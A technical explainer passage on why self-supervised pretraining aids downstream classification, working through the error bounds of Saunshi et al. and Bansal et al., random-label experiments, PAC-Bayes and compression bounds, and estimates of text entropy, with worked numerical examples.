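# Why self-supervised pretraining helps classification: the error bounds of Saunshi et al. and Bansal et al. and the theory around them

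## Pretraining on one task, classifying on another: the two questions a theory must answer

Self-supervised learning trains a machine-learning model on unlabelled data. The model works at a task whose correct answers come from the data itself, such as predicting the next word in a sentence or the correct orientation of a photograph. Researchers call this a pretext task because they seldom care about it for its own sake. To reach its answer, the network first turns each input into a vector of numbers, called its representation or features. Researchers want these features because they are often useful for another task, called the downstream task, for which labels exist but may be scarce.

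It is not obvious why pretraining on one task should help with another. Training a model to predict words involves no labels for whether a film review is favourable, yet a very simple classifier can often predict this from the model's features. Two papers from 2020, one about language models and one about self-supervised learning in general, proved bounds on different aspects of such a classifier's error.

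### Three pretext tasks

In next-word prediction, the model receives the beginning of a text and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, give the example "The food was", after which a model might put high probability on "delicious", "expensive" or "bland". The correct answer is the word that came next in the corpus, so every word of ordinary text supplies a training example.

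Designing a pretraining task for images takes a little more invention. Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, rotated each picture by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and trained a network to identify the rotation. People photograph things upright, so there is usually one right answer, except for pictures of round objects. They argue that a network can hardly do this task without locating the main object and recognising what it is and how that kind of object normally stands. They chose right-angle rotations partly because flipping and transposing the pixels produces them exactly, whereas rescaling an image leaves faint traces that a network could detect without learning anything about objects.

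Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise that two altered versions of a picture belong together. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method of this kind called SimCLR. SimCLR takes a batch of N images and makes two random variants of each by cropping, distorting the colours and blurring. For each of the 2N variants, the network must pick out its partner from the other 2N − 1. A variant and its partner form a positive pair, and the rest count as negatives.

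In SimCLR, a network trained with only one kind of alteration could identify the positive pairs almost perfectly and still learn poor features. Chen and colleagues suspect that cropping allows a shortcut, because two crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution, and colour histograms alone are enough to tell images apart. Distorting the colours as well made the pretext task harder and the features much better. Success at a pretext task therefore doesn't guarantee success downstream, and a theory has to find the extra condition under which it does.

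### Frozen features and the linear probe

To measure how useful the features are for classification, researchers usually freeze the network's weights and fit a linear classifier on top. This classifier is called a linear probe, a name that goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). If r(x) is the feature vector of input x, the probe has a weight vector wₖ and an offset bₖ for each class k, computes the scores wₖ · r(x) + bₖ, and predicts the class with the highest score. With SimCLR's 2,048-dimensional features and ten classes, the probe has 20,490 adjustable numbers. The labels are used to fit only these numbers, not the millions of weights in the network.

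A linear probe on SimCLR features classified 76.5% of ImageNet test images correctly, matching a standard ResNet-50 trained entirely on labels. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The rotation features nearly matched full supervision on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Gidaris and colleagues froze the first two blocks of their network and trained only a third block with labels, so their classifier was somewhat more powerful than a linear probe. It reached 91.16% accuracy, compared with 92.80% for the same architecture with full supervision. With random weights in the frozen blocks, accuracy was still 72.50%, so the architecture and classifier account for much of the accuracy without any pretraining.

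Classification accuracy also depends on which layer the features come from. In a four-block rotation network, a classifier on the second block reached 89.06% accuracy, while one on the fourth reached only 61.73%. Gidaris and colleagues attribute this to the later blocks specialising in rotation.

Linear probes are still the usual way to evaluate pretrained features. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 99.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a linear probe on self-supervised features, and *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) fits one on 50 ImageNet images per class to compare image encoders inside larger models.

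### Splitting the test error

The error of a probe on new data is its error on the training data plus the difference between the two:

test error = training error + generalisation gap.

A classifier can have high test error because its training error is high or because the gap between training and test error is large. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *For Self-Supervised Learning, Rationality Implies Generalization, Provably*, fitted a linear probe on SimCLR features of CIFAR-10 and got 94% of the training images and 92% of the test images right. The test error of 8% is thus 6% training error plus a gap of 2 percentage points. Their probe on features from a small network trained with the contrastive method MoCo v2 had a smaller gap, 1.4 points, but a test error of 32.4%, because its training error was 31%.

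A theory of pretraining has two questions to answer. The first is whether pretraining produces good features, meaning that some linear classifier on them has low error. The second is whether the training accuracy of a probe, the simple classifier fitted to those features, carries over to new data. Saunshi and colleagues address the first question for next-word prediction. They show that a language model within ε of the best achievable loss supports linear classifiers whose excess loss is of order √ε on a certain class of tasks. Bansal and colleagues address the second for any pretraining method, by splitting the gap between training and test accuracy into three measurable parts and bounding one of them by the complexity of the probe alone.

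The first question corresponds closely, but not exactly, to the training error. Saunshi et al. bound the expected loss of the best possible linear classifier, which is the loss that would remain with unlimited labelled data. The training error of a fitted probe approximates this loss but is usually slightly lower.

Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, used this stand-in to measure the sources of error in 169 pretrained image models. They divided the training error into a part due to the limits of the architecture and a part due to pretraining's failure to make the classes linearly separable. They divided the generalisation gap into a part due to the probe's finite data and a part due to the encoder's. Poor separability used to be the largest source of error, but the error it caused fell steadily between 2016 and 2019. Since SimCLR,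 the largest source has been the probe's generalisation.

Reducing one kind of failure can increase the other. In their collection, SwAV reached 76% accuracy and MSN 74% when the probe was trained on all of ImageNet's labels. With only three labelled images per class, SwAV reached 37% and MSN 63%. SwAV's features were more separable, but a probe needed more data to use them.

Dubois et al. note that the encoder and the probe usually train on the same images, the encoder without the labels and the probe with them. If the features were fixed before the training images were drawn, textbook results for linear classifiers would bound the gap between training and test accuracy. Those results do not apply directly when the images are shared, even though the probe is linear, because a large network might produce useful features only for the images it has trained on.

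### Random labels and the trouble with capacity

The same question had already proved hard to answer for networks trained on labels from start to finish. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one and trained standard networks without changing any settings. A small Inception network with 1,649,402 parameters, trained without data augmentation or regularisation, fitted the random labels perfectly but had a test accuracy of 9.78%, about what guessing would give. Trained the same way on the true labels, it reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 85.75% on the test set. Fitting the random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.20% of over a million random labels.

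The older way to bound a generalisation gap uses capacity, a measure of the richness of the class of functions a model can represent. One such measure, the Rademacher complexity, takes random labels of +1 and −1, finds the function in the class that agrees with them best, and averages that agreement over many draws. For two-class problems, a standard bound says that test error is at most the training error plus the Rademacher complexity plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. A class containing only the two constant answers, "always +1" and "always −1", has a complexity of about 0.004 on 50,000 points, which adds little to the bound. A class that can fit any random labelling has complexity 1, so the bound on the error is at least 100%, which is vacuous because it holds for every classifier.

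The VC dimension, the largest number of points that a function class can label in every possible way, has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n points in d dimensions. For the CIFAR-10 training set, that is 103,072 weights, about a sixteenth as many as their Inception network had.

The two Inception runs shared an architecture, a training procedure and a set of images, but the gap was 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones. Any bound that depends only on what the runs had in common must cover both, so it cannot fall below 90 points for either. Theorists knew before 2016 that big networks could represent functions that fit random labels, and the experiment showed that ordinary training can find them. An extended republication, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*,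 turned the experiment into a test for any proposed measure of generalisation. A measure that takes the same value on true and random labels cannot be the explanation.

Bansal and colleagues repeated the experiment with linear probes on frozen features, including those from AMDIM, another contrastive method. Their results appear here beside those for Inception.

| CIFAR-10, no augmentation when fitting labels | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
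|---|---|---|
| Inception, trained throughout on labels | 100% / 86% | 100% / 10% |
| SimCLR features, linear probe | 94% / 92% | 22% / 10% |
| AMDIM features, linear probe | 94% / 87.4% | 18% / 10% |

The probes cannot fit noise, which is encouraging. But Bansal and colleagues warn that this does not by itself imply a small generalisation gap, because the encoder was pretrained on the same training images.

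### Wilson's reply

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, accepts the experiment and disputes the moral. Rademacher complexity and VC dimension do fail here, Wilson agrees, but other bounds, some of them decades old, do not. The simplest is the countable-hypothesis bound. Before looking at the data, assign every possible classifier h a prior probability P(h), with the total at most 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every h satisfies

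test error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

The bound now depends on the prior probability P(h) of the classifier h that training found, rather than on the size of the class. If shorter descriptions get higher prior probability, a classifier that compresses to C bits has ln(1/P(h)) of at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C.

With n = 50,000, δ = 0.05 and no training errors, a network that compresses to 1,000 bytes has a test error of at most 24%. The bound reaches 100% at about 18 kilobytes, and for the Inception network stored naively, at four bytes a parameter, it would be about 1,900%. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes, however well it is compressed, so its bound is above 100%. The bound can therefore be informative on true labels but is necessarily vacuous on random ones, as it must be to pass the randomisation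 test.

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the idea from one classifier to a probability distribution over classifiers. Wilson cites one that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters to at most 16.6%, with 95% confidence. Wilson also shows that much simpler models can fit noise, including a degree-150 polynomial that penalizes higher-order terms more heavily, and concludes that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did."

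*How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) shows that for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best obtainable guarantee depends only on how much prior probability falls on classifiers with low training error. In many of the tightest results for image networks, the prior comes from training on part of the data, and the final guarantee is close to what one would get by using the remaining data as an ordinary test set. Such a bound is valid, but it does little to explain why the network generalises.

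However, generalization bounds for deep networks are no longer usually vacuous. When Bansal and colleagues wrote, the non-vacuous bound they cited for ImageNet limited the error to 96.5%. *Requential Coding* (2026) gives compression-based bounds for language models that improve as the model grows, in step with the true test loss. These bounds depend on the information in the whole network. Bansal and colleagues avoid vacuous bounds differently. Their complexity term covers only the probe, and for the rest they rely on measured assumptions about how the probe behaves under label noise.

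### The quantities in the derivations

Both 2020 papers rest on a few standard quantities, and one small example illustrates most of them. In this example, the true distribution p of the next word after a certain review gives "good" probability 0.8 and "bad" probability 0.2. A model's distribution q gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat.

The cross-entropy of q under p is the average of −ln q(w) over words w drawn from p. Here it is −0.8 ln 0.6 − 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.592. Language models train by minimising this number over a corpus. It cannot fall to zero here, because the next word is uncertain under p itself. A perfect model, with q = p, would score 0.500, the entropy of p.

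The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the loss minus that floor, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) ln(p(w)/q(w)). In the example, it is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.092, the difference between 0.592 and 0.500. KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the distributions agree. It is not symmetric, since swapping p and q gives 0.105. A language model's suboptimality ε is the distance of its loss from the lowest achievable value, so it equals the KL divergence between the true and predicted next-word distributions, averaged over contexts.

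A network produces scores, which may be any real numbers, and the softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 0.405 for "good" and 0 for "bad" give e^0.405 = 1.5 and e^0 = 1, so the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probabilities. In a language model, a word's score is the inner product of the context's feature vector and the word's own vector. SimCLR's loss has the same form, with candidate images in place of words. The score is the cosine similarity of two feature vectors divided by a constant called the temperature, and the loss is the cross-entropy of picking the true partner. With one partner at similarity 0.9, one negative at 0.1 and a temperature of 0.5, the scores are 1.8 and 0.2, the partner's probability is 0.83, and the loss is 0.18.

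Mutual information measures how much knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the one they would have if independent. If A is a fair coin toss and B is a report of it that is right nine times in ten, then I(A;B) = 0.368 nats. This would rise to ln 2 = 0.693 if the report were always right and fall to 0 if it were right half the time. Bansal and colleagues use mutual information to measure how far a classifier's predictions depend on the noise in its training labels.

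Classification error is awkward to optimise because it jumps from 0 to 1 as a score crosses zero, so both theory and practice use a smoother surrogate loss. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the sign of the classifier's score s be its prediction. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − ys) and the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−ys)). When y = +1, a score of 0.5 is barely correct and gives a hinge loss of 0.5 and a logistic loss of 0.474. A score of −0.5 is a mistake and gives losses of 1.5 and 0.974. Both losses are 1-Lipschitz, meaning that they change by at most as much as the score does. Every mistake has a hinge loss of at least 1, so an average hinge loss of 0.2 guarantees an error rate of at most 20%. A classifier that outputs zero for everything has hinge loss 1 and logistic loss 0.693, so a bound above those values is vacuous.

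By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities of any event under p and q differ by at most √(KL(p‖q)/2). In the running example the actual difference is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and the bound is 0.214, which is nearly tight. Summed over all outcomes, the absolute differences come to at most √(2 KL(p‖q)). Saunshi and colleagues use this to show that a small excess in cross-entropy implies a small change in a classifier's scores, and Bansal and colleagues use it to show that little mutual information implies little memorisation. The square roots in both of their bounds come from this inequality. Near certainty the inequality is loose. If an event has probability 0 under p and 0.02 under q, the KL divergence is 0.0202 and the bound is 0.10, five times the actual difference. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) works through several sharper versions for this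 case.

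## From next-word prediction to classification error

Saunshi and colleagues use a language model's next-word probabilities for a text as the text's features and bound the loss of the best linear classifier on those features. They argue that the true next-word probabilities would be enough to solve many classification tasks. They then prove that a model with low enough cross-entropy does nearly as well, because its probabilities are close to the true ones.

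### Classification as sentence completion

Suppose you want to know whether a film review is favourable, and you know the true probability of every possible next word. You could compare the probabilities of ":)" and ":(". The happy face is more likely after a favourable review, so the sign of the difference predicts the label. But most of the probability after a finished review goes to words that start sentences, such as "The". Adding a prompt like "This movie is" to the end of every review helps, because the likely next words then include "good" and "boring". For news articles, the prompt could be "This article is about".

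All of these are linear classifiers on p\*(s), the vector of true next-word probabilities after a text s, with one entry for each word in the vocabulary. To compare the two faces, the weight vector v has +1 for ":)", −1 for ":(" and 0 for everything else, and the score is v · p\*(s). With the prompt, v can have a positive weight for "good", a larger one for "amazing" and a negative one for "boring".

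Saunshi and colleagues call a task (τ, B)-natural if some weight vector with entries between −B and B has an average loss of at most τ when applied to the true next-word probabilities. Any task is natural for some τ and B, so the definition is only informative when both are small. The limit on the weights matters because large weights magnify small differences between probabilities, including those caused by a model's mistakes.

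A vocabulary of four words is enough to show how this works. Half of the reviews are positive and half negative, and the true next-word probabilities are:

| | good | bad | the | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a positive review | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| After a negative review | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

"The" and "a" are equally likely after both kinds of review, so they can't help distinguish them. With weight B on "good" and −B on "bad", a positive review scores 0.3B − 0.1B = 0.2B and a negative one scores −0.2B. The hinge loss is zero only if positive reviews score at least 1 and negative ones at most −1, which B = 5 achieves. A smaller B can't, because the two scores must differ by at least 2 and weights between −B and B can separate them by at most 0.4B. With B = 2.5, the scores are ±0.5, so every review is still classified correctly, but the hinge loss is 0.5. The task is therefore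 both (0, 5)-natural and (0.5, 2.5)-natural.

Now suppose a prompt doubles the total probability of "good" and "bad" from 0.4 to 0.8, and the probabilities become (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) after positive reviews and (0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1) after negative ones. The scores are then ±0.4B, and B = 2.5 is enough for zero loss.

### Where τ and B come from

Saunshi and colleagues also give an informal argument for what determines τ and B. They divide the vocabulary into indicative words, such as "good" and "boring", and irrelevant ones, such as "a" and "very". They assume that the review gives no further information about the label once an indicative word is known, and that an irrelevant word adds no information about the label to what is already in the review. They also assume that the indicative words have the same total probability α after every review.

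Let g(s) be the probability that review s is positive minus the probability that it is negative. Averaging over the next word w gives

g(s) = Σ p\*(w|s) [P(+|w) − P(−|w)] + (1 − α) g(s),

where the sum runs over the indicative words. Moving the last term to the left and dividing by α gives

g(s) = Σ p\*(w|s) [P(+|w) − P(−|w)] / α.

So g is a linear function of the next-word probabilities. The bracket lies between −1 and 1, so no weight is larger than 1/α. This gives B = 1/α, which is small if the task's indicative words are common.

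For τ, use g(s) itself as the score. Let m be the probability of the less likely label for a given review. Even the best possible classifier is wrong with probability m, and the average of m over all reviews is called the Bayes error. The score g(s) has size 1 − 2m and points towards the likelier label. Its expected hinge loss is therefore

(1 − m) × 2m + m × (2 − 2m) = 4m(1 − m),

which is at most 4m. Averaged over reviews, τ is at most four times the Bayes error. This is informative only for fairly clear-cut tasks, since a Bayes error of 25% already gives τ ≤ 1. A score of exactly +1 or −1 for the likelier label would have a loss of only 2m, but that score is not in general a linear function of the word probabilities.

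In the four-word example α is 0.4, so the argument gives B = 2.5, half the value needed for zero loss. The example breaks the first assumption because the next word does not determine the label. Its positive reviews are certainly positive, yet "bad" follows them one time in ten. If the next word did determine the label, and a review followed by "good" with probability 0.3 and "bad" with probability 0.1 were positive three times in four, weights of ±2.5 would give a score of 0.5, which equals 0.75 − 0.25, and a hinge loss of 4 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.75. The formula B = 1/α is best read as a guide to B's order of magnitude.

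### The theorem and its proof

A real model's probabilities p(s) differ from p\*(s). Its suboptimality ε is the average KL divergence between the two over texts from the pretraining distribution. The downstream task draws its texts from a different, usually much narrower distribution. The transfer coefficient γ is the largest number, at most 1, such that every text is at least γ times as likely in pretraining as in the task. If film reviews make up a thousandth of the corpus and follow the same distribution as the reviews in the task, γ is 0.001.

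Theorem 4.1 of Saunshi and colleagues states that, for a (τ, B)-natural task, the best linear classifier on the model's probabilities has

loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε/γ).

To prove it, take the weight vector v that achieves loss τ on the true probabilities, and apply it unchanged to the model's. On text s, the score moves by

d(s) = v · (p(s) − p\*(s)).

The proof bounds the damage that these shifts can do.

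1. **From loss to score.** The hinge and logistic losses are 1-Lipschitz, so the loss on text s rises by at most |d(s)|. The average rise over the task is at most the average of |d(s)|. By Jensen's inequality, this is at most the root mean square, √(E[d(s)²]), with the average taken over the task's texts.

2. **From the task to the corpus.** A text with probability P(s) in the task has probability at least γP(s) in the corpus. Since d(s)² is never negative, its average over the task is at most 1/γ times its average over the corpus.

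3. **From score to cross-entropy.** No weight is larger than B, so |d(s)| is at most B times the sum of the absolute differences between p(s) and p\*(s). By Pinsker's inequality, that sum is at most √(2 KL(p\*(s)‖p(s))). Squaring gives d(s)² ≤ 2B² KL(p\*(s)‖p(s)), and the average of the right-hand side over the corpus is 2B²ε.

Together, the three steps show that v has a loss of at most τ + √(2B²ε/γ) on the model's probabilities, so the best classifier for those probabilities has at most that loss too. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so the theorem holds whether the model is a transformer or a table of word counts.

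Halving the added loss requires a fourfold reduction in ε because of the square root. A prompt that halves B has the same effect with no further training. But with the prompt, the task's texts end in "This movie is", and γ depends on these longer texts. Reviews that continue with these words may be rare in the corpus, so a prompt can lower both B and γ.

### Numbers for the four-word example

Here τ = 0, so the added loss is the whole bound.

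| B | ε (nats) | γ | Bound on the hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 2.5 (with the prompt) | 0.001 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 71 |

A classifier that gives every text a score of zero has a hinge loss of 1, so the last three bounds are vacuous. With B = 5, the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.02γ. Two probability vectors differ by at most 2 in total, so the scores can't move by more than 2B = 10, and no model could reach the value of 71.

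Even the informative bounds are loose. Suppose a model gives "good" a probability of 0.2875 and "bad" 0.1125 after positive reviews, the reverse after negative ones, and the correct probabilities for the other two words. Its ε is then about 0.001. The original weights of ±5 give scores of ±0.875 and a hinge loss of 0.125, compared with a bound of 0.22. Raising the weights to ±5.8 brings the loss back to zero, which the theorem permits because it limits the weights only for the true probabilities. Mistakes do more harm when they vary from review to review, so that no single rescaling of the weights can correct them.

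### Counting the errors where they fall

Dividing by γ accounts for the worst case, in which all the model's errors are on the task's texts. If these texts make up a thousandth of the corpus, the average excess loss on them could be 1,000ε, with no excess loss elsewhere. Saunshi and colleagues expect errors to be spread more evenly in practice, and they prove a stronger theorem whose coefficient depends on the particular model's errors.

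For any weight vector v, compute the mean squared shift in score over the task's texts and divide it by the mean squared shift over the corpus. The refined coefficient is 1 divided by the largest such ratio over all v. In matrix form, let Σ_T and Σ_L be the averages of (p − p\*)(p − p\*)ᵀ over the task and the corpus. The largest ratio is then the largest eigenvalue of Σ_L^(−1/2) Σ_T Σ_L^(−1/2). Step 2 of the proof shows that no ratio can exceed 1/γ, so the refined coefficient is never smaller than γ and the new bound is never worse. (The paper's own text describes the coefficient as potentially "much smaller" than γ, which reverses its inequality.)

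If the model's mistakes on reviews are similar to its mistakes on other text, every ratio is about 1 and so is the coefficient, however rare reviews are. In the table's third row, this would reduce the bound from 7.1 to 0.22. The coefficient can exceed 1 if the model predicts reviews better than ordinary text. With ε = 0.1, it would have to be well above 1 for the bound to be useful, since the bound is already 2.2 at γ = 1. Nobody can compute the coefficient, because the errors are differences from the true probabilities, which are unknown. The refined theorem therefore only gives a reason why the worst case may not arise.

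### Evidence from GPT-2

To test whether real tasks are natural, Saunshi and colleagues used the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI with 117 million parameters. One task was the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which consists of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, with 6,920 for training and 1,821 for testing. The other was AG News, which sorts articles into four topics. They fitted logistic regression to four sets of frozen features:

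- GPT-2's own 768-dimensional feature vector;
- the probabilities of a short list of relevant words, with at most 30 entries (for SST, the two faces and twelve adjectives such as "charming", "flawed" and "boring");
- the probabilities of one or two "class words" per label, which for SST were just ":)" and ":(";
- a random projection of the whole probability vector to 768 dimensions.

| Test accuracy | SST | SST with prompt | AG News | AG News with prompt |
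|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 features | 87.5% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.1% |
| Up to 30 word probabilities | 82.6% | 85.4% | 83.8% | 86.1% |
| Class words only | 78.7% | 79.1% | 75.4% | 75.1% |
| Random projection | 67.5% | 76.4% | 58.5% | 63.7% |

The next-word probabilities of thirty well-chosen words did far better than 768 random mixtures of all the next-word probabilities, and those of two emoticons alone gave 78.7% accuracy on SST. This is good evidence that the information about sentiment is in the probabilities that the sentence-completion idea predicts. The features were still about five points better on SST and seven on AG News, so the word list doesn't account for everything in them.

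Counts of short word sequences make a useful baseline because they involve no language model. On SST they gave 80.9% accuracy, a little below that of the thirty word probabilities. On AG News they gave 92.4%, better than GPT-2's full features. AG News has over 100,000 labeled training articles, enough for a classifier to learn which words go with which topic without pretraining, so it is a weak test of pretraining's benefits.

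The prompts had roughly the effect the theory predicts. When Saunshi and colleagues used only the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as features, adding "The sentiment is" to each text raised accuracy by 4.7 to 8.0 points on four sentiment datasets. With the two emoticons as features, the prompt made less than a point of difference on three of the four. This fits the idea that prompts work by making the indicative words more probable, since "positive" is a natural way to finish the prompt and ":)" is not. The random projection gained the most from a prompt on SST, almost nine points, which also makes sense if more of the total probability now depends on sentiment.

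These experiments report accuracy with freely fitted weights, so they don't measure τ or B. They also use GPT-2's probabilities, whereas naturalness is a property of the true ones. No corpus repeats the same review often enough to count what comes next, so naturalness can't be tested directly. It can be argued for indirectly, because the proof of Theorem 4.1 also works with p and p\* exchanged in its first step. If weights of size at most B achieve a low loss on the model's probabilities, their loss on the true ones is at most √(2B²ε/γ) higher. But this only helps if ε is small, which also needs checking.

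### The square-root fit

Saunshi and colleagues also looked for the square root itself. They trained a model of GPT-2's size from scratch on film reviews from IMDb and product reviews from Amazon, and saved checkpoints along the way. For each checkpoint they measured the cross-entropy x on held-out text and the logistic loss y of a linear classifier on SST. The classifier used conditional mean features, which are averages of the word embeddings weighted by the model's probabilities and obey a similar theorem. They then fitted the curve

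y = a√(x − b) + c.

In the theorem's terms, b is the lowest achievable cross-entropy, c is τ and a is √(2B²/γ). All three are unknown, so they were fitted. The fitting procedure tried 100 values of b, ran a linear regression for a and c at each, and kept the b with the highest correlation. The resulting curve follows the checkpoints reasonably well.

This is weak evidence for a square root in particular. The curve is almost straight when b is far below the data and bends sharply when b is close to the data, so the formula can fit many smooth increasing relationships. The theorem also gives only an upper bound, so any curve below that bound is consistent with it. The experiment shows that the classification loss fell as the language model improved, at least within a training run. It can't show that cross-entropy determines the classification loss, since different models with equal cross-entropy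 can have quite different downstream accuracy.

### The unknown entropy of text

Calculating ε requires subtracting the entropy of text from the model's cross-entropy. The cross-entropy is easy to measure on held-out text, but the entropy is hard to measure because every model's cross-entropy is only an upper bound on it.

Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English by having people guess the next letter, and thought that it levelled off after about 100 characters of context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the exercise with four language models. On C4, a large collection of web text, the loss per character was still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters of context. Scheibner et al. think the entropy per character may tend to zero as the context grows. On poems, the loss did seem to level off. Three of the four models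 agreed almost perfectly at long contexts, which supports the measurement, but similar models may miss the same patterns, so they could all still be far from the true entropy.

Researchers estimate the floor by extrapolation. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) fits curves to the falling losses of four models on C4 and gets limits between 0.71 and 0.84 bits per character. At 4.8 characters per token, which is typical for English, that range is about 0.43 nats per token wide. In the four-word example, the bound became vacuous at ε = 0.02 even with γ = 1, so the uncertainty about the floor is about twenty times the ε that would have to be measured.

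ε can still be roughly estimated for a strong recent model. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from released models to a loss floor of 0.593 bits per byte with 512 bytes of context. Kimi-K2-Base had the lowest loss of any released model in this setting, at 0.638. If the extrapolation is right, ε for Kimi-K2-Base is about 0.044 bits per byte, or 0.15 nats per token. With γ = 1, the four-word bound would then be 2.7. Zero hinge loss on any task requires B to be at least 1, because the score never exceeds B, and even B = 1 gives a bound of 0.54. For current models, Theorem 4.1 is better evidence about which quantities matter than about how large the classification loss will be.

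### Bounds on the pretraining loss

The suboptimality ε is an average over all the text that the pretraining distribution could produce, but training only minimises the loss on a finite corpus. A full theory would therefore also bound the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a language model's training loss and its expected loss on new text. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) split the expected loss into the entropy of text, the excess of the training loss over that entropy, and the generalisation gap. The excess and the gap add up to ε, and the paper's theorem is about the gap.

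Finzi and colleagues build on the countable-hypothesis bound, in which a classifier with a short description has a small generalization gap. That bound requires independent examples, and the words of a document are not independent. Earlier bounds of this type counted each document as a single example. Because language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, those bounds required more than hundredfold compression, which ruined the models' performance. Finzi and colleagues instead keep each context fixed and ask how the loss would change if the next token were drawn again, which lets them count every token.

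Let N be the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, V the size of the vocabulary and b the number of bits used to store each parameter. The model's description length per training token is C ≈ (N/D) b ln 2, in nats. With high probability,

expected loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap.

Here Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The term √(2C) appears because the model's predictions are mixed with a uniform distribution to limit the loss on any token. The quantisation gap is the loss added by storing the parameters at low precision. The leading term has C where previous token-level bounds had √C, which makes it about three times smaller at C = 1/9.

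Their worked example uses V = 50,000, 3 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, about the best ratio for a fixed computing budget. C is then roughly 1/9, and the four terms are 1.22, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.10, which sum to about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss of such a model is around 2 nats, so its expected loss is at most about 3.8. Uniform guessing would give about 11, so the bound is far from vacuous.

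Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on the Pythia models, whose training data and checkpoints are public, with each parameter stored in 4 bits. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because compression damaged it too much. For the others, the bound improved with model size because Σ and the quantisation gap shrank. The two largest terms did not shrink, because C stays constant when parameters and tokens grow in proportion. Estimating description length instead from how quickly the loss falls during training suggests that the information in a model grows only roughly as the square root of its size. The resulting bounds are worse for the Pythia models but improve faster with scale.

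The guarantee still can't be used in Theorem 4.1. If we knew only that the generalisation gap was below 1.8 nats, the added classification loss could be √(2 × 1.8) = 1.9, even with B = 1 and γ = 1. Also, ε is an average over new contexts, while the token-level bound averages only over contexts in the training data and applies to the compressed and smoothed version of the model. In practice, held-out text gives a much more accurate estimate of the expected loss. The bound is useful as an explanation of why models with billions of parameters don't overfit badly.

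Other recent bounds are looser or rest on simpler assumptions about text. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) replaces the number of parameters with the effective dimension of a model's internal features. With 200,000 calibration samples, it bounds the loss of GPT-2 Small at 14.84 bits per token. Guessing would give 15.62, and the measured loss is 7.37. The bound for the larger Gemma-2B is better, at 13.60 bits against 17.97 for guessing. With 32,000 samples, the GPT-2 bound is vacuous because it rises to 20.11 bits, which is worse than guessing. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) assumes that each token depends only on a fixed number of earlier ones. It bounds the gap for a loss that stops falling once the right token leads the others by a set margin.

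### From the best classifier to a fitted one

Theorem 4.1 does not guarantee that a limited number of labels is enough to find a good linear classifier, even if the language model is perfect. GPT-2's probability vector has 50,257 entries and SST has 6,920 training sentences, so a linear classifier on the full vector has about seven weights for every label and could probably fit even random labels.

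The limit on the weights helps only if the classifier uses few words. With k word probabilities, n labelled texts and weights of at most B, the Rademacher complexity is at most B√(k/n). For B = 5 and the SST training set, this bound is 0.33 with thirty words. With the whole vocabulary it is 13.5, which is useless because no score can be larger than 5. Choosing thirty relevant words by hand therefore supplies information that the classifier would otherwise have to learn from the labels.

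Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, includes the missing term and bounds the excess risk of a linear probe by the sum of a representation error from pretraining and an estimation error from the finite labelled sample. The probe uses the model's low-dimensional features instead of the full list of probabilities, so it has far fewer weights to fit. Wang still requires the evidence for each class to be close to a linear function of the features. This condition links the task to the pretraining, much as naturalness does for Saunshi and colleagues. Most of the pretraining analysis also assumes unlimited text.

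## What a low-dimensional softmax model learns

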